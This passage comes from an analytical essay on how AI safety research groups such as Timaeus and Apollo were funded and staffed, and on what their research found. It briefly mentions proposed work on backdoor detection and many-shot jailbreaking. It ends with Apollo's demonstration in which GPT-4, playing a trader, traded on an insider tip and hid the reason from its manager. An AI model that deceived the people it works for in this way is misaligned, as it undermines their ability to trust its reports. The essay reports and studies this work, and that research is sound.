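The calculation also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of earlier investors' stakes when a startup issues new shares. Timaeus or its successor raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If each year's donors had received newly issued shares amounting to a fifth of the organization, the 2023 donors would have kept about half of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The return would fall from 53x to about 27x, and the regrants would be worth $3.9 million, less than Manifund's total budget.

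Much of the growth also came from the funder's increased spending. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A group could therefore have received a much larger grant in 2026 than in 2024 without having improved. Dividing 53 by this sixfold increase gives about nine.

#### Money raised and research value

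Even a perfect version of this calculation would only measure fundraising. A grant's size reflects the future research the funder expects from the team. Coefficient Giving approved the $160 million for a new organization before it had done most of the work. By this measure, a researcher who settled an important question on a small stipend and never raised money again would have a return of zero.

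A better way to judge a research grant is to look at what the researchers did with it. In Manifund's *Final update and close-out* (August 2026), Hoogland went through the four studies that Timaeus had proposed in 2024:

- **Tests based on understanding a model's internals.** Some of the ideas went into a paper on measuring models' complexity. Timaeus never published the rest, partly because other researchers had reached some of the key ideas independently.
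- **Finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.** Timaeus did not build a detector. Someone else completed a similar project successfully, using a closely related method.
- **Models' bias towards simple solutions.** This led to a position paper and to *Patterning*, a 2026 conference paper on correcting biases in the models that score other models' answers during training.
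- **Many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples overcomes a model's safety training.** Timaeus did not do this study but worked on related questions.

The results are mixed, which is normal for research, especially on a fraction of the planned budget. None of this affects the 53x figure.

#### The best case and the average grant

Manifund suggested that Timaeus might be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure, so the 53x figure is weak evidence about a typical grant. EA Funds expects most early grants to yield modest returns or none, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. Its former fund, the LTFF, made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

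Manifund partly accounted for this by comparing the grant's return with its entire regranting budget. Under its assumptions, this one success returned $7.6 million on a $5.2 million programme, which is about 1.5x rather than 53x. It estimates a return of about 10x for Apollo, based on a guess that the company raised around $20 million from investors in 2026.

### Were the founders lucky with their timing?

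Apollo and Timaeus both launched in 2023, when interest in AI safety was growing quickly. Manifund began regranting that year, and the UK held an AI safety summit. Perhaps any capable group could have grown then, regardless of who first funded its founders.

However, money for AI safety was not plentiful everywhere in 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed the previous November, along with its charitable fund, which had become a major source of grants. The LTFF had also become stricter.

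#### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

In September 2023, four months after Apollo launched, Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field had more capable people than its organizations could employ. He acknowledged that a founder is biased on this question. He thought joining an existing organization was normally wiser than starting one, but that AI safety was an exception.

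His evidence came partly from Apollo's own hiring. Apollo had many more applicants who met a reasonable standard than it could hire, and he thought those applicants could have staffed a handful of new groups. Across the field, he guessed that there were between 2 and 20 suitable people for every position. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method for this estimate.

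Hobbhahn also thought the field had to grow very fast. He assumed 100–500 people were working on alignment full-time and compared this with the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project. If alignment were equally hard, the field would need to become hundreds of times larger. He thought that a handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years, which he preferred, would probably require new ones.

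He expected many of the new groups to fail, but thought this would do little harm. Their staff would learn useful skills and could move to other groups, and many of them could not have contributed at all without these jobs. He suggested that funders offer teams of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person for about a year. A team of five at the top of that range would cost $1.5 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy had just given Apollo.

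#### A funder's reply

A senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy replied that AI safety was a top priority and that the funder wanted to spend more on it. But someone who read Hobbhahn's essay and tried to start an organization might not find it easy to raise money from Open Philanthropy.

Part of the problem was that the officer was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical research. The officer had avoided open calls because there would have been too many applications to handle. New organizations had also caused complications that academic and career grants had not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or doctorate.

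An LTFF manager said that even if the fund raised twice as much money, it would probably support more independent researchers before it supported most new organizations.

Both replies weaken the idea that 2023 was an easy year to found a research group. A promising individual could still get a stipend, but going on to found a group was harder. This may also help explain why so few grantees founded anything.

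Peter Favaloro, who joined Open Philanthropy's technical safety work, later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding too much. But he also reported that his colleagues, looking for opportunities they had missed, were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Hobbhahn and Favaloro could both be right, because Hobbhahn's argument was about capable people, while Favaloro was looking for finished plans.

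#### Funding in late 2026

Money is now much easier to find. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, more than in all of 2025. According to Manifund, SFF recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round after expecting to recommend $14–28 million. Manifund also expects several newer funders to give $100 million or more this year.

Coefficient Giving still says staff time is its main limit. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post, estimates that one new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A commenter who had evaluated applications for SFF asked why good groups were still short of money, and named Apollo as one of five that could each use another $10 million. The author replied that such a group might be looking for a wider range of donors, have plans below Coefficient's bar, or be waiting for someone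 to have time to assess it.

The funder's attitude to founders has changed the most. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was wary of paying people to start organizations, but *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* now advertises for a recruiter to find such people. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, one person without a legal entity can apply for $200,000–2 million to develop an idea over 9–18 months. Even the minimum is more than the grant that started Timaeus. If the work goes well, the founder can apply after three months for a second grant of up to $20 million.

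If lack of money was the main obstacle in 2023, many more groups should now grow from one researcher's idea. It is too early to tell whether this is happening, because groups founded this autumn will not reach their second anniversary until late 2028.

### Which groups struggled to raise money?

If timing explained everything, other groups from the same years should have done about as well. Several did not:

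- Arkose encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to move into safety research. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 of them, and 78% said that the first call had sped up their involvement. It closed for lack of funding.
- The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, could not raise enough from its usual kinds of donors. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would close within 30 days without more money.
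- Apart Research sought $954,800 to pay eight full-time staff and other costs for a year, or about $119,000 per person. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* reports that it might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically. Reaching eight employees had not made it secure.

Arkose and the Center for AI Policy did not do alignment research, so funders may have turned them down for reasons that would not apply to Timaeus. Ruthenis is a closer comparison. In *Novel research agenda towards a comprehensive theory of interpretability*, Ruthenis asked Manifund's donors to support one person's research agenda and raised nothing.

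The closest match to Timaeus is Cadenza Labs, an interpretability group that started in the same MATS cohort as Hoogland. In his 2023 essay, Hobbhahn named Hoogland and Cadenza's research lead as two people whose work he would fund with more than $500,000 for a year if he had the money. He thought both were probably many months ahead of what they had published.

Cadenza had four members and an LTFF grant that lasted until the end of September 2023. Its members were probably the four MATS researchers who had received $167,480 to work on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. If so, Cadenza started with more money than Timaeus did.

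Cadenza then asked on Manifund for enough money to continue for another three or six months and to expand. At the $6,000 per person per month that Timaeus started with, three months would have cost about $72,000. Manifund's *Cadenza Labs* lists small donations, including one of $5,000 and one of $100. Cadenza may have found money elsewhere, but it had to look after its first grant had ended. Timaeus had SFF's $455,000 within a few months of its first grant, while the six-month project was still running. For these two groups, the timing and size of the second grant probably mattered more than the first grant did.

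## How much did co-founders, mentors and senior scientists matter?

Cadenza Labs and the team behind Timaeus each had four members, so team size cannot explain why Timaeus got its second grant so much sooner. Their members' skills may explain more. One of Timaeus's four was a university mathematician who had supervised master's and doctoral students and run his own academic group.

### Four jobs at Timaeus

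The team's first proposal on Manifund credits that mathematician, Daniel Murfet, with the idea of developmental interpretability, which he proposed in a plan that grew out of an online learning community he had founded. His idea gave Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel a research agenda, and they found an audience for his mathematics by explaining the theory to alignment researchers.

In their launch announcement, van Wingerden and colleagues named Murfet research director and Hoogland executive director. Van Wingerden, who had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, took on strategy and outreach. These roles overlapped. Hoogland and van Wingerden together wrote an accessible account of one of the first papers, and MATS describes Hoogland as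 leading several research projects as well as working on outreach and operations.

Murfet also connected Timaeus to other researchers. Of the 13 outside collaborators it named at launch, six were at the University of Melbourne, and five of those were doctoral students. Two of the students, Edmund Lau and Zhongtian Chen, were lead authors on the first two papers Timaeus listed. A founder with no university connection would have had to find such collaborators and probably pay them.

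Murfet worked at the university until early 2025, when he left academia to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. He gave up a tenured post at about the time Open Philanthropy made its two large grants. The grants may have allowed him to leave, or his plan to leave may have helped persuade Open Philanthropy to make them. Either way, Timaeus had a senior scientist's help for more than a year before he relied on it for his income.

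At the launch, Murfet still asked for advice from people who had built scientific institutions, a task he considered far harder than running an academic group.

Murfet's reputation became more useful as the organization grew. Resolution expects to attract leading theorists partly because of its two senior scientists, Murfet and Geoffrey Irving. Irving played an important early role in developing training on human feedback, the main technique companies now use for alignment.

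Resolution's founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, but not Gietelink Oldenziel. The group could carry on without him in a leading role partly because Hoogland also did outreach. Murfet would have been much harder to replace, because few people knew both the mathematics and the alignment problem.

### The first team at Apollo

Apollo Research had no professor, but it had other research leaders besides Hobbhahn. According to its 2023 hiring notice, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer led the behavioural testing team with guidance from Hobbhahn, while Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun led the interpretability team with guidance from Lee Sharkey. With Sharkey there, Apollo could pursue both halves of its agenda from the start.

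Sharkey also made the group more credible. Tristan Hume, one of the regrantors who funded Apollo, wrote that Hobbhahn and Sharkey had both published work that contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, a way of splitting a model's activity into simpler features. He had met them both and trusted them to do a good job.

The third leader, Chris Akin, was chief operating officer, and Apollo Research still listed Akin in that post in November 2026. Public accounts give few details of Akin's daily work. But Apollo had to manage an office, visas, pensions and confidential models within months of its launch, and the time Akin spent on operations left Hobbhahn and Sharkey more time for other work.

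Apollo also had enough people to survive an early departure. When Beren Millidge left, on good terms according to Hobbhahn, seven people remained. One departure from Kosoy's two-person group would halve it.

Timaeus and Apollo each launched with a second person who could direct research and someone whose main job was operations. Orthogonal was still looking for managers and operations staff when it launched. This may be part of the reason it stayed small, but good colleagues are also more likely to join a founder whose project already looks promising, so the difference in teams could partly be a result of the founders' prospects.

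### Hubinger as mentor, funder and adviser

Evan Hubinger supervised Hoogland at MATS, helped fund the first Timaeus project and then became one of the organization's two named advisers. He also mentored Hobbhahn and helped fund Apollo. He may have trained both founders well, chosen people who would have succeeded anyway, or given them access to money that others could not get.

Training probably shaped Apollo more than Timaeus. The subject Hobbhahn studied under Hubinger became Apollo's main focus, whereas Hoogland built Timaeus around a theory he learned from a future co-founder.

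Hobbhahn's case shows more evidence of selection than Hoogland's. Many mentors would have considered Hobbhahn promising on his record before MATS, whereas Hoogland was a newcomer with less of a record to judge.

Access to funders seems to have mattered most for Timaeus, since Apollo already had larger funders when Hubinger contributed. Manifund encourages this use of personal connections. In its 2025 guidance, it calls Hubinger's grant to MATS less exciting than grants to his MATS mentees, who have less money and visibility.

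Hubinger thinks mentoring matters. In a Manifund grant write-up, he said he was normally somewhat sceptical of "totally independent alignment work", and that doing it without any mentorship did not have a fantastic track record. He made an exception for the applicant because of their earlier research. One would expect a mentor like Hubinger to value mentoring, but he also applied this view when spending a limited budget.

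A respected mentor or referee does not guarantee continued funding. Cadenza's founders probably had Wentworth's recommendation for their first grant, but they still had to look for more money after the grant ran out.

### Do founders need co-founders?

Company founders are usually advised to find a partner. *Solo vs. Co* (Howell and Bingham, 2019) lists the reasons: co-founders can write code, plan strategy, pitch to investors, support operations and share the emotional strain. Many venture capitalists are reluctant to fund a solo founder. The investor Paul Graham put having a single founder first on a list of mistakes that kill startups.

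A partner can also catch a researcher's errors before they waste months of work. Byrnes gets this kind of checking from readers and his coworker Seth Herd, so it does not require a co-founder. Dividing the work is harder to arrange informally, because a colleague who comments on drafts is unlikely to run a payroll or spend weeks on a funding application.

Greenberg and Mollick (2020), in *Sole Survivors*, tested the usual advice by surveying people who had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They emailed 65,326 project creators, of whom 12% completed the survey and another 4% answered part of it. They kept only respondents who had formed a company, partnership or non-profit. Their main comparison covers 3,526 ventures, which had started between six months and six years earlier.

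Their regressions without control variables imply these outcomes:

| Number of founders | Running as a for-profit business | Running as a non-profit or artistic venture | Not operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 24% | 8% |
| Two | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| Three or more | 46% | 36% | 17% |

Greenberg and Mollick found that Kickstarter ventures with solo founders were about half as likely to have stopped as those with teams. Controlling for industry, experience, money raised and other differences had little effect on this result. Solo founders also earned more revenue than pairs and about as much as larger teams. Greenberg and Mollick suggest that people who succeed alone on Kickstarter have skills broad enough to manage without co-founders, and that they avoid the disputes that slow teams down.

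Solo founders were less likely to be running a non-profit, but this does not show that their non-profits failed more often. Each venture could fall into only one column, so the lower figure may mean that fewer solo founders wanted a non-profit.

#### How far this applies to research groups

Everyone in the Kickstarter sample had already raised money from the public, and nearly half the projects were in the arts. Someone who can make and sell one product may need a partner less than someone who wants to start a research programme. Data on companies from the accelerator Y Combinator and the database Crunchbase do point to a disadvantage for solo founders, although it is smaller for those with broad or deep experience.

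The founders also chose whether to work alone, so the averages may not show what adding or removing a partner would do. Someone with many skills, for example, may feel less need for a partner and also be more likely to succeed. Greenberg and Mollick call their research descriptive for this reason.

Macro Hive's *Successful Start-Ups Build Strong Founding Teams* summarizes research that avoids this problem by using the premature deaths of founding team members, which startups did not choose, to estimate how much those people had contributed to their startups' employment, revenue and survival. The conclusion favours strong teams, as the title indicates. But losing a colleague in the first years may do more damage than never having had one, because the others have organized their work around that person.

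Survival is also a poor measure of growth. Byrnes would count as a success in a survey like this because he has kept his research going since 2021, but he has had only one salary to cover. In this research, "solo" means having no co-founder, and solo founders can still hire staff.

The results are a good reason not to treat a co-founder as a requirement for alignment groups. They are weaker evidence that the particular people Timaeus and Apollo had didn't matter. Murfet brought an agenda that Hoogland could not have produced alone, and someone like Murfet would probably not have joined as an employee on the salary Timaeus could offer in 2023.

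### Should the field encourage more founders?

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little credit to people who build organizations. A founder can recruit and train many researchers, whereas someone who joins a group adds their own work to it. Kidd reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, while the number of employed researchers was growing by only 25%. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but at 25% a year it would grow about sixfold.

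Kidd also thought that the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, so they are less likely to enjoy seeking investors and launching products. He proposed that funders ask explicitly for new organizations, that podcasts interview more founders, and that research hubs introduce founders to advisers and donors.

#### The critics

One commenter agreed that more people should start organizations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. The commenter believed the best organizations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem while running them, although even this was not a great predictor. A safety organization can keep going without helping anyone, whereas a company with a bad idea usually loses its customers, so a safety organization depends more on its leaders' judgement. The commenter wanted future founders to demonstrate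 that judgement by publishing, or to spend a substantial period with a mentor who had.

The same commenter feared that rapid growth would make talent harder to assess. Kidd had argued that grantmakers and training programmes could keep their standards high as more people applied. The commenter replied that rejected applicants would push back, and that some would learn to imitate whatever the selectors were looking for.

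Another critic said multiplier effects are easy to overestimate because people tend to drift from the right problem to an easier one that does not matter. The critic said MATS had done this by dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems.

#### Kidd's answers

Kidd agreed that founders should work out their ideas carefully and that founders of research organizations should often lead papers. But he did not think they all had to publish original research or write on forums. His examples of success included Apollo and METR, as well as organizations that mainly train people or provide office space.

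Kidd had felt little pressure from unsuccessful applicants, and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all improved at MATS. The first commenter thought the typical participant had become worse, and claimed that half of participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said that was wrong. He thought the commenter was noticing a move from theory to experiments, which Kidd welcomed.

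This disagreement is partly about what counts as quality. Better coding scores would not reassure someone who thinks the field lacks strategic judgement. The commenter also pointed out that a falling acceptance rate fits either view, since more people trying to impress the selectors would lower it too.

#### The dispute applied to these cases

Hobbhahn and Hoogland fit the critics' description of a good founder. Both had written about alignment for other researchers before they launched anything, and both had spent time with an experienced mentor.

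But Kosoy, Byrnes and Leake had also written at length about their own theories, and none of them built a large team. Writing may show that someone understands a problem without making them able to recruit or raise money. Kidd's argument better fits this evidence, and also the fact that Timaeus and Apollo each put a founding member in charge of operations.

Leap Laboratories is harder for the critics to explain, because Jessica Rumbelow had a research record and the company still drifted in the way they feared, moving on to crops and materials.

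These cases cannot test Kidd's broader claim about founders who are not researchers, because the way the groups were chosen meant that nearly every founder had done research. A fair test would also need organizations started by managers or engineers with no research record.

### Incubators for founders without a team

Incubators try to provide some of what Hoogland and Hobbhahn got from their colleagues and mentors. On Manifund, Kidd names Catalyze Impact among the incubators he would like to see funded.

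Catalyze Impact ran a pilot programme in London in the winter of 2024–25 for founders from any country, whether they planned a charity or a company. It gave them mentors, advisers, shared office space and introductions to a network of early donors. Eleven organizations took part, and at least seven of them listed only one founder. So the programme did not require participants to have a co-founder already, and many still had none when it ended.

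Some of the seven were looking for colleagues. Jacques Thibodeau, who was building tools to automate alignment research, sought $400,000 for three technical co-founders and other startup costs. Diogo Cruz of Anchor Research, which studies how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks, wanted $50,000–200,000 to bring in other researchers. Jai Dhyani's Luthien, which develops practical ways to control untrustworthy models, wanted $500,000 to hire several engineers and a project manager. Luthien already had a seed grant for part of this.

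Catalyze's published results are early. Several groups had raised some money, and TamperSec, which protects AI chips from tampering, had built two versions of its hardware. Three other programmes, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also supported TamperSec, so its progress is weak evidence of how much Catalyze contributed. The pilot groups are not quite two years old, so it is too early to say whether any of them has scaled.

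An incubator can introduce a founder to a senior scientist, but few senior scientists are available. Resolution says the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one reason funders do not spend more. It admits it may be worsening the shortage by recruiting the same people. It also does not currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, as Hoogland did when he arrived at MATS.

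## How much did an early experiment with a measurable result matter?

Founders often have to convince people who cannot judge the theory behind their work. An early, affordable experiment can help if outsiders can check the result and it bears on whether the agenda works. Timaeus had a way to estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity from singular learning theory. Apollo had tests that measure how often a model deceives the people it works for.

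### What the LLC measures

If a model has a single parameter, w, and its loss is lowest at w = 0, how far can w move before the loss rises by more than a small tolerance, ε?

If the loss is w² and can be at most ε, w can lie anywhere between −√ε and √ε. That interval is 0.2 wide when ε is 0.01 and 0.02 wide when ε is 0.0001. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the interval is about 0.63 wide when ε is 0.01 and still 0.2 wide when ε is 0.0001.

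Making the tolerance 100 times stricter therefore shrinks the interval by a factor of 10, or 100^(1/2), for w², but only by a factor of about 3.2, or 100^(1/4), for w⁴. The LLCs are these exponents, 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

A real network has millions or billions of parameters, so the interval becomes a volume, V. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume shrinks roughly like this:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

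Here c is a constant and λ is the LLC. Some models need an extra logarithmic factor. If all *d* parameters of a model behaved like w², λ would be *d*/2. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Parameters can also compensate for each other. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the two together have an LLC of only 1/2.

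A low LLC means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so someone could describe the solution without giving every parameter precisely. Halving an already small tolerance for extra loss adds about λ bits to the description, where λ is the LLC.

The LLC also appears in a formula by Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who developed SLT. The formula applies to Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, most of the probability lies in the region where this sum is lowest:

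n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, but a local learning coefficient (LLC) that is 10 lower. A Bayesian learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 117,000 samples, then switches to the complex one. The founders of Timaeus hoped to find similar switches in ordinary training. But ordinary training is not Bayesian, and *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) acknowledges that the link between it and Bayesian learning is still a hypothesis.

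### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead measure how much the loss rises when they disturb the trained parameters:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss over sampled parameters − loss at the trained parameters), with β = 1/log n

They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at the trained parameters. Each step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards the starting point and adds random noise. The researchers discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest. If the loss is flat in many directions around the starting point, the noise can move the parameters some distance without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

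The one-parameter examples show why this works. With perfect sampling and no pull, the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so the same multiplication gives 1/4.

The researcher has to choose the strength of the pull. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a study of small models that learn to sort, the pull must let the samples cover the valley around the trained parameters but keep them from reaching neighbouring valleys. This choice becomes important in large models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

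### Could the method work, and did the predicted stages exist?

Timaeus wrote in its first progress report that it had started out unsure whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities in networks of a useful size, and whether the theory's predictions held in realistic models. It also did not know how often a network's internal structure forms in phase transitions, or whether these transitions were detectable.

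#### Checking the estimates against known answers

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficients. These networks multiply their inputs by one matrix after another, so they can do no more than a single layer could, but their loss has a complicated shape. In a 2024 revision of the paper, the estimates closely matched the known values in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

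The group also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. Most of the networks reached a training loss of zero, so training loss could not distinguish them. The true LLCs of these networks are unknown, so this experiment could only compare estimates with each other.

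#### Looking for transitions

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a tiny network that has to fit six features into two dimensions. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon, and a better one arranges all six as a hexagon. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 and raises the theoretical LLC from 7 to 8.5. The LLC rises by 1.5 because three parameters that were free to vary become fixed, and each adds 1/2. Timaeus reported detecting transitions of this kind with the estimated LLC.

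Language models were a harder test. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a second model with about 50,000 parameters that had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided the training at the points where the curve briefly levelled off. Only then did they look for changes in what each model did and how it was organized. Both models had five stages. These are the language model's:

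| Training steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which word fragment usually follows another |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences, and how to use position in the text |
| 6,500–8,500 | Components that attend to the previous fragment |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text |
| 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

Other training runs had similar stages. In the smaller model, the LLC showed clear boundaries that standard measures of the loss's curvature did not. But researchers will probably find changes in any stretch of training they search, and Hoogland and colleagues did not establish that changes in the LLC caused the changes in behaviour. Their account of training also did not explain why the LLC fell during some stages.

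The results also changed the original hypothesis. Timaeus had expected abrupt transitions, but the changes in these models were not necessarily fast, so the group began calling them "developmental stages". This made the claim easier to satisfy, though a smooth LLC curve with no levelling off would still have contradicted it.

#### Measuring one part at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used the same 3-million-parameter model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). The model has 16 attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of the text it uses. The team estimated the LLC of a single head by freezing the rest of the model. They could also replace the training data with, for example, computer code to see how much of the head's information concerned code.

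When the team grouped the heads by how their LLCs changed during training, the groups matched the heads' functions, which the team had classified by other means. In the second layer, heads with low LLCs ran simple procedures such as matching brackets, while heads with higher LLCs had memorized a larger number of common sequences. Two induction heads finished with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. As the team expected, disabling that head harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters more than disabling the other did.

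Wang and colleagues could not guarantee that the values were accurate, because nobody knows the true ones. They trusted the values only for telling which of two heads was more complex.

These experiments were good ways to attract interest. The models were small, Google donated some of the computing for the study of stages, and Timaeus published its software. Someone who didn't know the mathematics behind SLT could still check whether the heads fell into sensible groups.

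### Did the results hold in larger models?

In early 2025 Timaeus reported that it could apply its methods to models with billions of parameters. It had feared that larger models would need far too many samples, but a few hundred often gave consistent results. Techniques borrowed from the algorithms that train models also made settings easier to choose.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) sought an independent check on these estimates. If the LLC measures complexity, models with higher LLCs should be harder to compress. The team rounded every parameter in language models from the open Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to one of a limited number of values. They then found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. As a model trained, this number and the LLC rose together in a nearly straight line (R² of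 0.98 or more). However, the team left some training checkpoints out of the fit and warned that the LLC estimates depend on the settings and probably differ from the true values.

The UK AI Security Institute paid for this work. Timaeus had a security application in mind, since someone stealing a model has less data to copy if the model compresses well.

#### From reading a model to shaping it

Timaeus also developed susceptibilities, a more detailed tool that measures how a component responds when the training data shift slightly towards a particular pattern. *Structural Inference* (2025) reports that susceptibilities separated known groups of attention heads in the 3-million-parameter model, and identifies sampling quality as the method's main limitation. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of patterns in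 a 14-million-parameter model. About half matched features that researchers had found with sparse autoencoders, a more common method.

Wang and Murfet worked in reverse, choosing the internal structure they wanted and calculating which training data should produce it. In one experiment, they changed the weight of the text that encourages induction heads and trained four models at each setting. Removing that text's influence almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Quadrupling it made them form sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

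Another experiment dealt with a problem closer to alignment. Wang and Murfet trained a model to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. The model could classify the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or just by checking that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Only unfamiliar strings, such as "))((", revealed which method it had learned.

Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each version of the data. With the original data, accuracy on the unfamiliar strings averaged 31%. After they added strings that were almost properly nested, all 100 models learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of brackets raised it to 50%. They had meant this second change to work by making counting more complex, but it worked mostly by making proper nesting simpler.

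The danger for alignment is that a model could pass every test in training while following a rule its developers did not intend. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that standard tests are therefore not enough, and that training might favour a simple, misaligned solution over a complex, aligned one. The bracket experiment shows that, in a toy setting, models can differ in hidden ways and data can favour the wrong rule. It does not show that human values and their dangerous substitutes differ in the same way.

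#### An outside test

The most demanding check was *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), in which three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles studied a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as it learned to close brackets. They identified the 26 components responsible for this by disabling or altering parts of the model. Then they estimated the complexity of all 144 components and compared the two sets of results.

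At the end of training, disabling components with higher LLCs tended to have a larger effect, though the agreement was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean identical rankings). On brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified the responsible components, the correlation was 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also found that, under standard settings, the usual sampling method moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the immediate surroundings of the trained model. If the samples were pulled back toward the trained model strongly enough to prevent this, they reflected little except the pull.

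When the team kept the samples close enough to preserve the model's predictions, the ordinary curvature of the loss accounted for almost all of the estimate. This is awkward for Timaeus's agenda, because researchers could already measure curvature without SLT. However, estimates from the usual, wider-ranging samples tracked how well the model learned the distance to the last unmatched bracket, while none of the closer measurements did. The usual method may therefore detect something real in large models that is not quite the quantity SLT defines.

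The test covered one model and one artificial task, but Timaeus had raised millions of dollars and merged into Resolution before anyone outside the organization published a test this detailed. The early experiments made the agenda worth pursuing but did not show whether it was right.

Others are still working on the theory. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) adds to the small set of networks for which mathematicians can at least bound the LLC. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies susceptibilities to simple theoretical computers whose internal structure is known exactly.

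### What happened to the safety applications?

In its mid-2024 proposal, Timaeus said the LLC was ready for models with billions of parameters and listed conferences for which it would finish each safety study. By then it had tested the method extensively only on models with millions of parameters. It was right that the method could run on larger models, but most of the safety studies took a different course:

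| Study proposed in 2024 | Planned submission | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How easily further training undoes safety training | Early 2025 | Not covered in the final report |
| How many examples in a prompt overcome safety training | Early 2025 | Not done; related work on small models |
| Whether safety training hides bad behaviour instead of removing it | May 2025 | A position paper, then *Patterning* |
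| A detector for backdoors | May 2025 | Not built |
| A test based on how a model reaches its answers | September 2025 | Not published; some ideas went into the compression paper |

In related work, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of searching for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. On models of artificial sequences, the method beat the standard one in some cases but not others.

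The shortfall in donations explains only part of the gap. In early 2025, Timaeus had about $2.5 million for the year and aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for the most advanced models within 6–12 months. None of the papers in its final report on the proposal does so.

Hoogland says *Patterning* is aimed at biases in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The experiments in its January 2026 version used the 3-million-parameter model and the bracket task. Ji and colleagues cite a separate 2026 paper that applied these methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which is closer to practical use.

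These papers do not show that the LLC can reveal a dangerous goal that ordinary tests miss, that reweighting data can make a leading company's model safer, or that the estimates stay reliable in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Apollo's tests for scheming

Apollo's results needed much less explanation, and officials could understand them without knowing how neural networks work. In its demonstration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to make money. The model traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

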